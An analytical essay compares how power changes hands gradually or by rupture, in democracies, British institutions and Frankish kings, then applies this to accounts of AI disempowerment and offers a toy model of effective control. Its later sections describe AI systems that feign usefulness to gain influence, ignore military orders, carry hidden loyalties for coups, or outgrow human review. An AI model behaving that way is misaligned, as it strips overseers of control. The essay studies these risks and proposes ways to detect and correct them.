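In these data, a democracy "breaks down" when it becomes a closed autocracy, or when it becomes an electoral autocracy and either holds an election or stays in that category for five years. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections, but they are not free and fair enough for the country to count as a democracy. A country can become one through a change no larger than the ones before it.

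In 2019, Lührmann and Lindberg wrote in *A third wave of autocratization is here* that it was still an open question whether Hungary would become authoritarian. Two years later, Boese and colleagues listed it as a democratic breakdown, although there had been no coup and Viktor Orbán had been prime minister throughout. Mexico's position is less clear. Nord and colleagues count it among the most recent breakdowns in their 2026 report, but they mark it as borderline because the margin of error around its scores extends into the democratic range.

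Some of the 77 per cent of declining democracies that broke down went through a transfer without rupture, in which an elected leader gradually took control away from voters, courts and parliament while elections continued.

### Coups and takeovers

Researchers need to know how each democracy fell to tell ruptures from other breakdowns. In Good Authority's *The hunt for stable democracy*, Milan Svolik counted 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. Military coups caused 55 (61 per cent), and 27 (30 per cent) followed a takeover by the elected leader.

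A coup is sudden by definition, but a takeover can be gradual. *Cases of Democratic Breakdown 1950 to 2008* (2021) includes Peru, where President Alberto Fujimori shut down Congress with the army's support in April 1992. This was a self-coup, in which a leader already in office seizes further powers all at once. The same list includes Sri Lanka, where J. R. Jayewardene created a powerful presidency through constitutional changes in 1978. Svolik's category also covers Vladimir Putin and Hugo Chávez, who concentrated power over years. Sudden breakdowns made up 61 per cent of the total if none of the 27 takeovers was sudden, and 91 per cent if all of them were. Neither figure counts the eight breakdowns of other kinds as sudden.

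Many coups overthrew democracies that had not been eroding, so even a precise figure would not show how often slow erosion ends in rupture. The share has probably also fallen since 2008. Lührmann and Lindberg report that democracies used to break down suddenly, but that leaders now tend to weaken them gradually while keeping up an appearance of legality. They suggest that open violations have become riskier, since a stolen election or a coup can bring mass protests and foreign sanctions. Svolik's *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014) adds that new democracies eventually become much safer from coups, but not from takeovers by their own leaders.

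A fast decline need not be a rupture either. Nord and colleagues calculate that only six one-year falls in liberal democracy anywhere since 2000 were larger than that of the United States in 2025. Five of those were military coups and the sixth was a self-coup in Tunisia. By their measure, legislative checks on the American president weakened by a third that year, while elections remained largely unaffected. Whether this was a rupture depends, as with the Parliament Act of 1911, on whose control is at issue and over which decisions.

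The share of slow democratic erosions that end in rupture is unknown because the published counts do not separate these cases. To estimate it, researchers could take the 84 completed declines in Boese and colleagues' data, exclude those in which the decline had lasted less than, say, three years, and check whether control changed hands through a single datable act in each of the rest. Such a study would still miss countries like Mali, where the erosion did not show up in the scores.

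### Recovery

In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) counted how often a decline was followed by a recovery. A recovery had to begin within five years of the end of the decline and raise the score by at least 0.10. Of the 204 declines that ended between 1900 and 2022, in autocracies as well as democracies, 98 (48 per cent) were followed by a recovery. Since the mid-1990s, the figure is 32 out of 46 (70 per cent).

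The 70 per cent is probably too high. The calculation leaves out another forty declines that were still under way in 2022. Because a decline is counted only once it has ended, quick recoveries are overrepresented. If all forty began after the mid-1990s and none recovers, the share will drop to 32 out of 86, or 37 per cent.

Most declining democracies break down, but nearly half of declines still end in recovery, usually after the breakdown. Of the 44 recoveries in countries that started as democracies, 39 passed through a period of autocracy first. These recoveries vary widely. In Argentina, the rupture was followed by a quick but brief recovery. The military took power in 1962, and the country's score fell from 0.49 to 0.27 within a year. Elections followed in 1963, and the score reached 0.51 by 1964, but the recovery ended with another coup in 1966.

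In Zambia, by contrast, the government began restricting assembly and free expression under President Michael Sata and continued under his successor, Edgar Lungu. Lungu seemed secure by 2021, but he lost that year's election to an opposition that had organised quietly against him. This was a reversal in the sense used here because voters regained control through the ordinary rules, although V-Dem records a breakdown during this period. The recovery may not last, and the 2026 report by Nord and colleagues cites Zambia as an example of how fragile a recovery can be.

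Most successful recoveries start early. In the V-Dem Institute brief, the average turning point comes four to six years after the decline began, or about one electoral cycle. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down has returned to its earlier level after a decline of more than ten years. One explanation is that leaders may use the extra time to fill the courts and the election commission with supporters. Another is that a strong opposition will often end a decline before the tenth year, so the long declines are mostly those in which the opposition was weak from the start. Both explanations fit the figures, but the same opposition would have done better by acting sooner only if the first is right.

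When a declining democracy avoids breakdown, voters have usually removed the leader responsible for the decline, as in Brazil in 2022 and Poland in 2023. Research cited in the brief found that attempts to remove such leaders by irregular means are the most likely to end in breakdown. An opposition that attempts a coup or an unlawful removal may therefore cause the breakdown it was trying to prevent.

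### When states replace their constitutions

American state constitutions are another set of cases that includes survivors. Some states have replaced theirs many times, while Massachusetts still uses the one it adopted in 1780. Cayton (2015), in *Why Are Some Institutions Replaced while Others Persist?*, analysed state constitutions and the make-up of state legislatures from 1834 to 2012. A state was more likely to replace its constitution when the people in politics had come to differ from those in politics when it was adopted. The risk was greater for "particularistic" constitutions, which contain specific policies as well as general rules of government.

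Suppose one constitution fixes the tax rate for railways and another leaves all taxes to the legislature. When farmers replace railway owners as the dominant group, they have to change the first constitution to change the tax, but they can do it under the second by passing a law.

Amendments let a state update an old constitution, which should reduce the pressure to replace it. But they often add specific policies, and if Cayton is right, these make a constitution more vulnerable to the next political change. The number of amendments is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to whether a constitution will last. Louisiana replaced its 1921 constitution in 1974, after more than 500 amendments, while Texas has amended its 1876 constitution more than 500 times and still has it. Alabama's 1901 constitution had over 900 amendments when voters approved a reorganised version of it in 2022.

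Cayton's result also conflicts with an earlier study by Christopher Hammons (1999), which found that longer and more detailed state constitutions lasted longer. One possible reason is that every specific provision gives some group a stake in keeping the document. States have mostly replaced their constitutions lawfully, through conventions and popular votes. This evidence therefore concerns when people stop adjusting old rules and adopt new ones, which they can do without a rupture.

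### Eighty years of adjustment in insurance

Conditions that seem to call for major change can persist for a very long time without producing it. Schneiberg (2005), in *Combining New Institutionalisms*, studied American property insurance, in which companies had formed associations to fix prices. By the late nineteenth century there were more than a thousand such associations. The companies sold their policies through independent agents, who each represented several insurers and earned a commission on every sale.

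Schneiberg finds that this system made only incremental adjustments for nearly eight decades, even though the conditions for fundamental change were present. Theories of institutional change predict that it should have given way early. Companies had trouble controlling their agents, and similar problems in other industries had led firms to take over distribution themselves. The price-fixing also attracted hostile investigations and antitrust laws, especially after 1880. The associations adapted instead of breaking up. Thirty-three states passed laws between 1909 and 1928 that let insurers keep fixing prices together if they accepted public supervision.

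In the 1950s, some states began to allow companies a little freedom to set their own prices, to improve the associations and push them to lower their rates. This gave an opening to companies such as State Farm and Allstate, which sold directly to customers and saved on commissions. They undercut their rivals by 10 to 40 per cent and eventually took nearly half of the home insurance market and over 60 per cent of the market for private cars. The associations survived in many places, but mainly as advisers.

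Schneiberg concludes that market problems and a loss of legitimacy were not enough for fundamental change, which also required a new model of how to run the business and public policies that let companies try it. In Soifer's terms, the industry had permissive conditions for decades before it had productive ones. Schneiberg built his theory from this single case, so the case cannot also test it. But it is evidence against the idea that adjustment always protects an institution, because the reform that ended the associations' dominance was another adjustment meant to improve them.

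Competition shifted control over prices to individual companies over about a decade, without any single decisive act. That was fast compared with the previous eighty years, but it was closer to a transfer without rupture than to a break. People losing control of a political institution may have armies or vetoes to resist with, and three well-documented cases show how much their outcomes can differ.

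### The British Crown

After the revolution of 1688–89, English monarchs still chose their own ministers and could veto bills. Queen Anne was the last to use the veto, in 1708, though no statute ever took the power away. In 1834 William IV dismissed a government that had a majority in the House of Commons. Its replacement failed to win a majority at the next election and resigned within months, and William had to take the old ministers back. In 1867 the journalist Walter Bagehot described the monarch's remaining rights as the rights to be consulted, to encourage and to warn.

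The written rules hardly changed, but the unwritten ones kept changing to match the balance of power. Parliament also compensated the monarchs. In 1760 George III gave up the income from the Crown's hereditary lands in exchange for £800,000 a year, which paid for his household and part of the civil government. He and his successors kept their palaces, their rank and a central place in public life. Because each loss was small and what they kept was pleasant, the monarchs never had a good moment to fight, as the bargaining model predicts when power shifts slowly.

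The loss of the royal veto was hard to see while it was happening, because nobody could know whether the power had lapsed until a monarch tried to use it. As late as 1913 and 1914, George V considered refusing his assent to Irish self-government, though he eventually gave it.

A monarch who wanted to resist would also have had trouble finding an army. From 1689 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to keep a standing army in peacetime, and Parliament renewed the law on military discipline for only about a year at a time. But Parliament had gained this control of the army through earlier ruptures, including a civil war, the execution of Charles I in 1649 and the invasion that drove out James II in 1688. The Crown's later decline may have been peaceful only because violence had already settled who controlled the soldiers.

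### The House of Lords

The House of Lords lost its veto in a much more open conflict. Reforms in 1867 and 1884 roughly quadrupled the number of voters for the House of Commons, while the Lords stayed mostly hereditary and overwhelmingly Conservative. Over time, the chamber's formal powers stopped matching the public support behind them. After the Liberals won a huge majority in 1906, the Lords blocked several of the government's main bills and, in November 1909, rejected the budget by 350 votes to 75.

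Two elections in 1910 left the Liberals in office. George V had secretly agreed to appoint hundreds of new Liberal peers if the Lords refused to give up their veto, and the government told the Conservatives in the summer of 1911. The Conservative peers could give up the veto and keep their majority in the Lords, along with a power to delay most bills, or resist and lose both the veto and the majority. In August the Lords passed the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114.

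The power of delay proved valuable to the Lords, who used it to hold up Irish self-government from 1912 until 1914. The government then suspended the new law because of the First World War, and the law never came into force. The later reforms also left the losers with something. In 1999, the Labour government agreed to let 92 hereditary peers stay for the time being, to ease the removal of the rest.

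Adjustment came too late to prevent a crisis here, but most of the peers chose not to fight to the end because they still had enough to lose. Neither side used soldiers. The decisive power was the king's legal right to create peers, which by 1911 he was expected to use on his ministers' advice.

### The last Merovingian kings

The Merovingian dynasty ruled the Franks, in what is now France and western Germany, from the fifth century. The mayors of the palace, who headed the royal household, gradually took over the royal lands and the command of the army. In 687 a mayor named Pippin defeated his main rival, and Pippin's family dominated the kingdom from then on. When King Theuderic IV died in 737, Pippin's son Charles Martel did not replace him and ruled for four years without a king. The government carried on, which is clear evidence that effective control had passed to the mayor.

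Charles's sons put another Merovingian, Childeric III, on the throne in 743, probably because they faced revolts and wanted a king's authority behind them. In 751 one of these sons, also called Pippin, had himself made king. According to annals written about forty years later, he first asked the pope whether it was right for kings to have no power. The pope replied that the man with the power should have the title. Pippin had Childeric's long hair, the mark of his dynasty, cut off, and sent him to a monastery.

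The best-known description of the powerless kings comes from Einhard, the biographer of Pippin's son Charlemagne. He wrote that they owned a single poor estate, travelled in an ox cart and gave ambassadors the answers they had been told to give. Einhard served the family that had replaced the kings, so he had reason to exaggerate. As late as about 710, a royal court ruled against the elder Pippin's son in a dispute with an abbey over market tolls. The kings therefore probably lost effective control later than Einhard implies, though they had lost it by 737.

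### Comparing the cases

| | British Crown after 1689 | House of Lords | Merovingian kings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the rules adjust? | Yes, mostly by convention | Not until 1911, then in stages | Not until 751 |
| Was the loss visible? | Only in part | Yes, from 1909 | Yes, by 737 at the latest |
| Did the losers get compensation? | Income and rank | Seats and a power of delay | None after 751 |
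| Who held force? | An army that depended on Parliament | Neither side used it | The mayors |
| Ending | Transfer without rupture | Rupture over the veto, then gradual reform | Transfer, then a formal rupture |

The Merovingian case shows that peace does not always depend on compensation. Childeric could have gained nothing by fighting, so Pippin did not need to buy him off. The mayors had kept their kings because preserving the old forms reassured rival nobles, who might have united against a new dynasty. In the 650s an earlier mayor had tried to put his own son on the throne, and his enemies had him killed. By 751 Pippin had the pope's approval, and his brother, who had shared power with him, had retired to a monastery, so Pippin had more to gain by taking the title than by preserving the old forms.

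British ministers never had the same reason to remove the monarch. They held office through elections and a majority in the Commons, and they expected to lose it, so a crown would have been of no use to them. A family that passes power from father to son has much more to gain from the title. This explanation rests on only two cases, a thousand years apart, but if it is right, old forms are more likely to survive when the new holders of power take turns than when one of them intends to keep it.

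Three cases cannot show how often each ending occurs or which condition matters most. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in sixteen ways, and these cases cover at most three of them. The cases can only disprove general rules, such as that a ruler who has lost all effective control must eventually lose the title too.

The two British cases are not independent either. The power to create peers survived because the Crown had kept its old forms, and a threat to use it had already helped to push through the Reform Act of 1832. By 1911 the elected government effectively controlled this power and used it to break the Lords' veto. So when the formal holder of a power loses control of it, whoever gains control can use it against an institution that still has some control of its own.

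## What accounts of gradual AI risk assume about the path

In every transfer described so far, control passed from one group of people to another that still depended on everyone else. After Pippin took the Frankish crown, he needed farmers, soldiers and priests as much as the previous king had. Several researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that once required human thought, could end this dependence. They agree that people might lose control slowly, but disagree about how the process would end.

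### Losing control without a break

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control for good even if AI improves steadily and no AI system ever tries to seize power. It starts with two reasons why institutions serve people. One is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions run on human labour and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. About 60 per cent of American economic output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Nobody has yet seen a modern economy without this dependence, so its effects are easy to overlook.

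In the next step, AI removes the dependence. A firm that insists on human review of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps humans in charge of its defences fears falling behind its rivals. Firms also stop training people for jobs they expect AI to take over, so the replacement happens sooner. People who lose their wages then also matter less as customers.

Suppose a state raises 100 a year, of which 80 comes from taxes on people's work. A general strike would threaten four fifths of its income. Thirty years later it raises 300, 270 from firms run mostly by AI and 30 from people's work, and it pays people 90 in benefits. People live better than before, but a strike would threaten only a tenth of the state's income, and the state could end it by withholding the benefits. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment,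 AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

Culture could change in a similar way. Beliefs have always needed living people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens if AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read.

These losses reinforce one another. People might ask the state to share out the wealth AI produces, but they would then depend more on the state just as it came to depend less on them. They might also ask it to protect them from manipulative AI content, which would give it more power over what they believe. Companies with growing profits could lobby against both measures. In making either request, people use an institution that still serves them to correct one that doesn't, and they rely on it more as its incentives to serve them weaken.

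Control could pass to AI systems without a rupture. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI systems which laws to pass and what the existing ones meant, much as the factory owner goes on signing contracts that only her manager understands. The argument even implies that ruptures become less likely. Kulveit and colleagues write that harmful systems have eventually collapsed when they failed to meet basic human needs, because those systems depended on people. An automated system might fail people for much longer without collapsing.

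The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a state that needs people less will serve them less. Kulveit and colleagues support it with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore ignore their citizens more easily. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Pensioners also do little paid work, yet they keep much of their influence through their votes. Neither example is conclusive, because Norway still needs human workers and soldiers, and many working voters expect to draw a pension one day. Still, the examples suggest that established political rights can outlast the economic dependence that helped create them, at least for some decades. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how fast the mechanisms they describe would work.

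### Collapse after accumulated damage

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) expects slow erosion to end suddenly. She contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes one overwhelming catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Accumulative risk is the earthquake case in Pierson's table.

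In her scenario, set in 2040, AI-generated fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and mass surveillance has spread to democracies. Any one of these problems might be manageable, but the economy, politics and the military are connected. For example, a government that has lost public trust is less able to deal with a failed power grid, and the failure reduces that trust further. Once these systems are fragile enough, a modest shock can spread through all of them.

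The two accounts imply different warning signs. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, institutions keep working well but increasingly serve something other than people, so fast growth and low crime don't show that institutions still serve people. In Kasirzadeh's, institutions work worse and worse, and one could in principle measure how long they take to recover from each shock. Her account explains how a collapse could follow a minor event, but it does not predict when, because she does not say where the critical threshold lies.

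Both accounts also need a separate argument for why people could not recover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress this in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They accept that disempowerment can happen without an acute disaster, but handing decisions to machines does not permanently disempower people as long as they can replace the machines or revise the arrangement. A severe collapse is not permanent either if enough people and knowledge survive to rebuild. Evidence that an early step is likely is therefore only weak evidence that the last step is likely.

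### A slow ending and a sudden one

The earlier essay *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, combined both endings, describing a world "going out with a whimper" and then one "going out with a bang".

In the slow part, AI gets better at reaching measurable goals, and the measures diverge from what people wanted. For example, trial and error can teach a machine to reduce the number of reported crimes, because anyone can count reports. Teaching it to prevent crime is much harder, since hiding crimes or discouraging complaints also lowers the count. For a while people notice such problems and fix the measures. Eventually the fixing becomes too complicated for human reasoning and has to be automated as well. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer.

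The sudden part of Christiano's account concerns AI systems that seek influence. Training rewards good performance, so it might not weed out systems that perform well in order to gain influence. They would behave usefully as long as people could still shut them down. Christiano expects a break once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. It would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack, when one failure could set off others. He thinks a society that is good at stopping small failures may never have a medium-sized one to warn it. In the friction model, too, a record of successful corrections gave no warning of the break.

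Christiano also described a quieter version in which military leaders one day issue an order and find it ignored. The discovery would be sudden, but the leaders would already have lost effective control, as the Merovingian kings had before 751.

In the comments on the essay, Christiano wrote that the slow phase might be brief in calendar time, with a takeover perhaps a year or so later. Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that a half-controlled world could last. He argued that people who still had fairly reliable AI would use it to repair the damage, while people who could no longer reverse the damage would soon lose nearly everything. If Shulman is right, slow erosion by AI is a short stage before either a reversal or a much greater loss.

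In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why reversal might become impossible. He imagined people delegating their work to something like 100 billion AI employees. People would then have no other way of getting the work done, and the system could stop anyone who tried to undo the change. The factory owner was similarly dependent on her manager once she could no longer draft a contract herself, but the manager could only quit, not block a dismissal.

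### The missing opposition

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual accounts of this kind are unlikely to come true as written. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he accuses two of them, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts to it. In his reading, both accounts include only reinforcing feedback, in which each harm makes the next one worse, and leave out balancing feedback, in which harm provokes a response that reduces it.

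Jedlička names several sources of such a response. People act on their beliefs about a technology even when those beliefs are wrong, just as a false rumour can start a run on a sound bank. If workers blame AI for layoffs that bad management caused, they will still organise against AI. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, protesters have gone on hunger strike against advanced AI, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did.

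He expects opposition to AI to meet resistance. People who work for AI companies or depend on their services could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by a movement of people who have lost jobs or autonomy. Some people who grow up with AI companions may also defend them, while others may feel watched or controlled and rebel.

Countries would also take different paths. Jedlička thinks the European Union may be better placed to absorb job losses because of its tradition of social protection, and that the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. In *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, Nagar and Eaves (2026) give other reasons to expect different paths. They treat AI as a critical juncture and expect institutions to diverge more if AI advances quickly and remains concentrated in a few countries. They compare it to the Black Death, after which lords in eastern Europe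 held down wages and serfdom grew stronger, while workers in western Europe gained power.

In reply to the point about countries, Kulveit and colleagues argue that if some states restrict AI and others don't, the strongest economies may end up in the states whose people have the least influence. Competition would then push the cautious states to follow. Divergence therefore helps only if a cautious state can stay cautious despite that competition, and if its success is visible enough for others to copy.

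Jedlička's most original idea is the "social singularity", an abrupt change in society caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is near. A technological singularity is a point at which AI begins to improve itself so fast that the future becomes unpredictable. The social change has to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest or a delayed law would not count. It could come years before such AI exists, and might prevent people from building it.

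Here, a social singularity would count as a rupture only if it openly changed who controls AI or under what rules. A government seizing the leading AI companies overnight would qualify, but a wave of panic that led only to a few new safety standards would not, even if it slowed AI development for years.

### Could people still revolt?

Jedlička's criticism is partly overstated. Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries on the way to collapse, and she mentions citizens who resist surveillance, although in her account governments respond with more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes and boycotts, and propose ways to strengthen human influence. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, posted before Jedlička's paper appeared, Kulveit also criticised "complete technological determinism" for denying that humanity could learn to act more deliberately. But Jedlička is right that neither account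 specifies when opposition would succeed.

Kulveit and colleagues' paper already contained the most direct reply to him. Governments have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or, as in Leipzig in 1989, stand by and let the government fall. AI could take over much of their work and help a state identify and stop protests before they spread. In Granovetter's crowd, arresting the one person willing to act alone would have kept the other 99 from acting.

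Jedlička mentions this reply but does not answer it in detail. His paper is only two months old, so there may be no published response to it yet. His historical examples do not settle the question. The Luddites show that disruptive technology provokes revolt, but the power looms stayed, and he acknowledges that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades.

A simple model with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. People start with 100 points of influence and lose 4 a year. In a year when they have H points left, they also win back k × H × (100 − H)/100 points, where k measures how effective their opposition is. This formula assumes that people try harder the more they have lost, but can fight back only with the influence they still have.

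With k = 0.2, their influence falls at first and then settles at about 72 points. This is the balancing feedback that Jedlička finds missing from the other accounts. Suppose that AI-supported policing halves k to 0.1. People can then win back at most 2.5 points a year, which is less than they lose, and their influence is gone within 48 years. For a while the opposition would seem to be working, because the net yearly loss shrinks from 4 points to 1.5 around the middle of the period. It then grows again as people run out of means to resist.

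Adding opposition to a gradual account therefore does not guarantee a different ending, because a movement can win the support of soldiers and officials only while humans still hold those jobs. This makes Jedlička's emphasis on expectation more important than his historical examples, since people who act on a forecast act early. But people whose losses are as small and comfortable as the British Crown's may never act.

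Jedlička does not say what conditions would lead to each branch, and he presents his paper as a way to widen the range of scenarios rather than as a predictive model. Almost any outcome would be consistent with the paper. He allows that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time until a sudden revolt interrupts them.

### Bargains between humans and AI systems

Other researchers treat humans and AI systems as two sides that might negotiate or fight. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining theory of war to AI systems with roughly human abilities. He thinks both of Fearon's explanations for war would apply especially strongly. An AI system's abilities are hard to measure, so each side could misjudge the other's strength. Sudden gains in ability could also create a commitment problem. His proposed remedies include better measurement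 and limits on how fast AI systems improve.

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), arguing that humans and AI systems with conflicting goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does. They propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can, so that each side would expect to gain more from years of trade than from a fight.

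As in the harbour example, trade preserves the peace only while it is worth more than betrayal. If AI systems need human work less every year, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, people will have less and less to sell, and AI systems will have less reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein's proposal could even speed up gradual disempowerment, because AI systems with property rights could accumulate the wealth that gives people their influence. The proposal also conflicts with one of the possible safeguards that Kulveit and colleagues list, which is to limit what AI systems can own.

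In the bargaining model, a slow shift of power stays peaceful because the rising side compensates the declining one. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, thousands of firms and agencies replace people for their own reasons, so there is no single actor on the other side that could make a promise or be attacked. People might then lose control without a settlement or a war. Goldstein's theory fits better if AI systems come to act together to pursue their own goals.

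### Breaks caused by other people

The side that strikes could also be human. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a small group might use AI to seize a state. Anyone who plans a coup today needs many helpers, and any of them may refuse or reveal the plan. AI systems that do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this obstacle. A head of state could demand systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later buys. A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan the takeover.

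The preparation could be slow and look like ordinary modernisation. An army that automates a tenth of its posts each year passes no obvious threshold, but at some point the remaining humans can no longer stop an unlawful order. The automation would then be a critical antecedent in Slater and Simmons's sense, because it would affect who could exploit a crisis. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems should refuse to help with coups, that outsiders should check them for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions should share access to the most capable ones. These measures are closer to Venice's rules against domination by one clan than to an attempt to stop automation.

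This changes how to read Kulveit and colleagues' reply to Jedlička. Automated forces that can defeat any revolt protect whoever controls them, even if that is not the lawful government. Removing the risk of revolution may therefore increase the risk of a coup.

Rival states could also cause a break. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that a government which expects a competitor to gain decisive power through AI may act first by sabotaging the competitor's projects or attacking its data centres. They recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though it did not do so. They also think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace by deterring any state from trying for dominance. Such an attack would be a break caused by expectation, as in Jedlička's theory, but a few officials could decide on it without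 any mass movement.

These accounts can describe different stages of the same history. Slow automation might weaken people's influence for years without a sudden break, and then make a coup possible or prompt a rival to attack.

| Account | What erodes | What could correct it | What would cause a break | Who would act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Institutions' need for human work and thought | Voters, regulators and international agreements, while people still have leverage | No break needed | Firms, states and consumers following ordinary incentives |
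| Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | Society's ability to absorb shocks | Recovery between shocks | A modest shock to a fragile system | Nobody in particular |
| Slow and sudden failure (Christiano) | Human understanding of automated systems | Better measures and restrictions, for a time | Many automated systems failing together | AI systems that seek influence |
| Social singularity (Jedlička) | Human control, at different speeds in different countries | Protest, strikes and regulation | The expectation of advanced AI | Social movements, governments and their opponents |
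| Bargaining (Goldstein; Salib and Goldstein) | The weaker side's bargaining position | Trade, enforceable contracts and slower gains in ability | A sudden shift in power, or a misjudgment of strength | Humans or AI systems |
| AI-enabled coups (Davidson and colleagues) | Leaders' need for human helpers | Checks for hidden loyalties and shared access to AI | A small group's decision to seize power | Heads of state, officers or company executives |
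| Preventive attack (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A state's security relative to its rivals | Deterrence | Fear of a rival's breakthrough | Rival governments |

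## How to model a gradual AI transition that may or may not break

Most accounts of gradual AI risk argue for one ending. To compare them, we need a model in which control always erodes at the same speed, but the erosion can end in reversal, transfer or rupture, depending on measurable quantities. We also need to define control, because "control of AI" can mean control over the machines or control over the outcomes people care about.

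### What effective control means

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom define control. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. An outcome that is certain anyway, such as the sunrise, doesn't count as a goal someone controls. Winning the lottery doesn't count because luck is not reliable.

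In their framework, an actor needs four things to be in control. It must be able to set and change its goals. It must be able to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way, which they call "requisite variety". And the people and machines that work for it must pursue goals close enough to its own.

This is much like the effective control that the factory owner lost. Her manager gained the control she lost, but Chin and colleagues also describe losses from which nobody gains control. For example, a court that receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can check loses some of its ability to reach sound verdicts, though no machine has taken over its decisions. The court may fail to recover that ability even if nobody resists the attempt.

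A firm's directors have effective control when they can set its aims, notice when AI's work departs from them, and take the work back. In 2024 the payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and the company slowed its hiring. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna started hiring people again. It had kept enough effective control to notice the problem and fix it, partly because it could still find people to hire.

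Approval procedures are weaker evidence of control. In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea launched a promotion with a slogan that many people took as mocking the country's democracy movement. An AI tool had allegedly suggested the slogan. Seven people reportedly had formal control through a four-stage approval process, but some signed without opening the attachments, and nobody submitted the slogan for approval when it was added later.

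For a state, we have to consider the government's control and the citizens' control separately. The government has effective control if it can set policy, find out whether officials and machines carry it out, and change it. Citizens have effective control over the government if they can replace it with one that can govern. A government can use AI to strengthen its own control at its citizens' expense, so a single measure of the state's control could rise while the citizens' share fell.

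Humanity has no central authority, agreed goals or designed procedure for pursuing them, but it has sometimes acted as if it did. When scientists noticed that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer has been recovering. Effective control at this scale could mean being able to respond to AI in a similar way. Dependence on the same few suppliers threatens that ability. Three companies supplied an estimated 88 per cent of the language models that businesses accessed through programming interfaces in late 2025. After a failure, thousands of firms may be unable to switch suppliers at once, even though a single firm could.

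### Seven variables

A model of the transition needs at least seven variables.

| Variable | Question | Possible measurement in a company |
|---|---|---|
| Formal control | Who may approve or stop an action? | A list of what AI systems may do without approval |
| Effective control | Whose decision would stand in a disagreement? | Trials in which staff overrule the AI |
| Speed of delegation | How much work passes to AI each year? | The share of tasks that AI leads |
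| Visibility | How much of the loss do people notice? | The share of planted faults that reviewers catch |
| Response threshold | How much visible loss makes people act? | Written rules for when to pause, and past pauses |
| Capacity to correct | Could people do the work or replace the system? | Output during a period without AI |
| Gain from breaking the rules | What would anyone win by defying them? | Time or money saved by skipping review |

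Effective control and the capacity to correct overlap, but a company can have one without the other. For example, it may be able to switch off its AI systems at any moment but still be unable to do the systems' work itself.

Some of these measurements come from *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes fourteen for companies that use AI to develop AI. The paper defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. A company with plenty of skilled reviewers can still have a gap if it skips reviews to save time.

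The gap can also open without anyone skipping anything. Suppose reviewers can check 1,000 pieces of work a week and catch every error in them. Staff produce 1,000 pieces a week, and 4 per cent contain errors, so the reviewers catch them all. Then AI raises output to 5,000 pieces and halves the error rate to 2 per cent. The work is better on average, but the reviewers can still check only 1,000 pieces, so about 80 of the 100 faulty pieces get through each week.

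### A toy model

This toy model uses invented numbers. Effective control starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 a year, while formal control stays at 1. People notice only a fixed share of the loss. They respond when the loss they notice exceeds 0.2, and the correction succeeds only if effective control is still at least 0.5.

| Share of loss visible | Year of response | Total loss | Visible loss | Control left | Correction |
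|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | Succeeds |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.55 | Succeeds narrowly |
| 0.3 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.30 | Too late |

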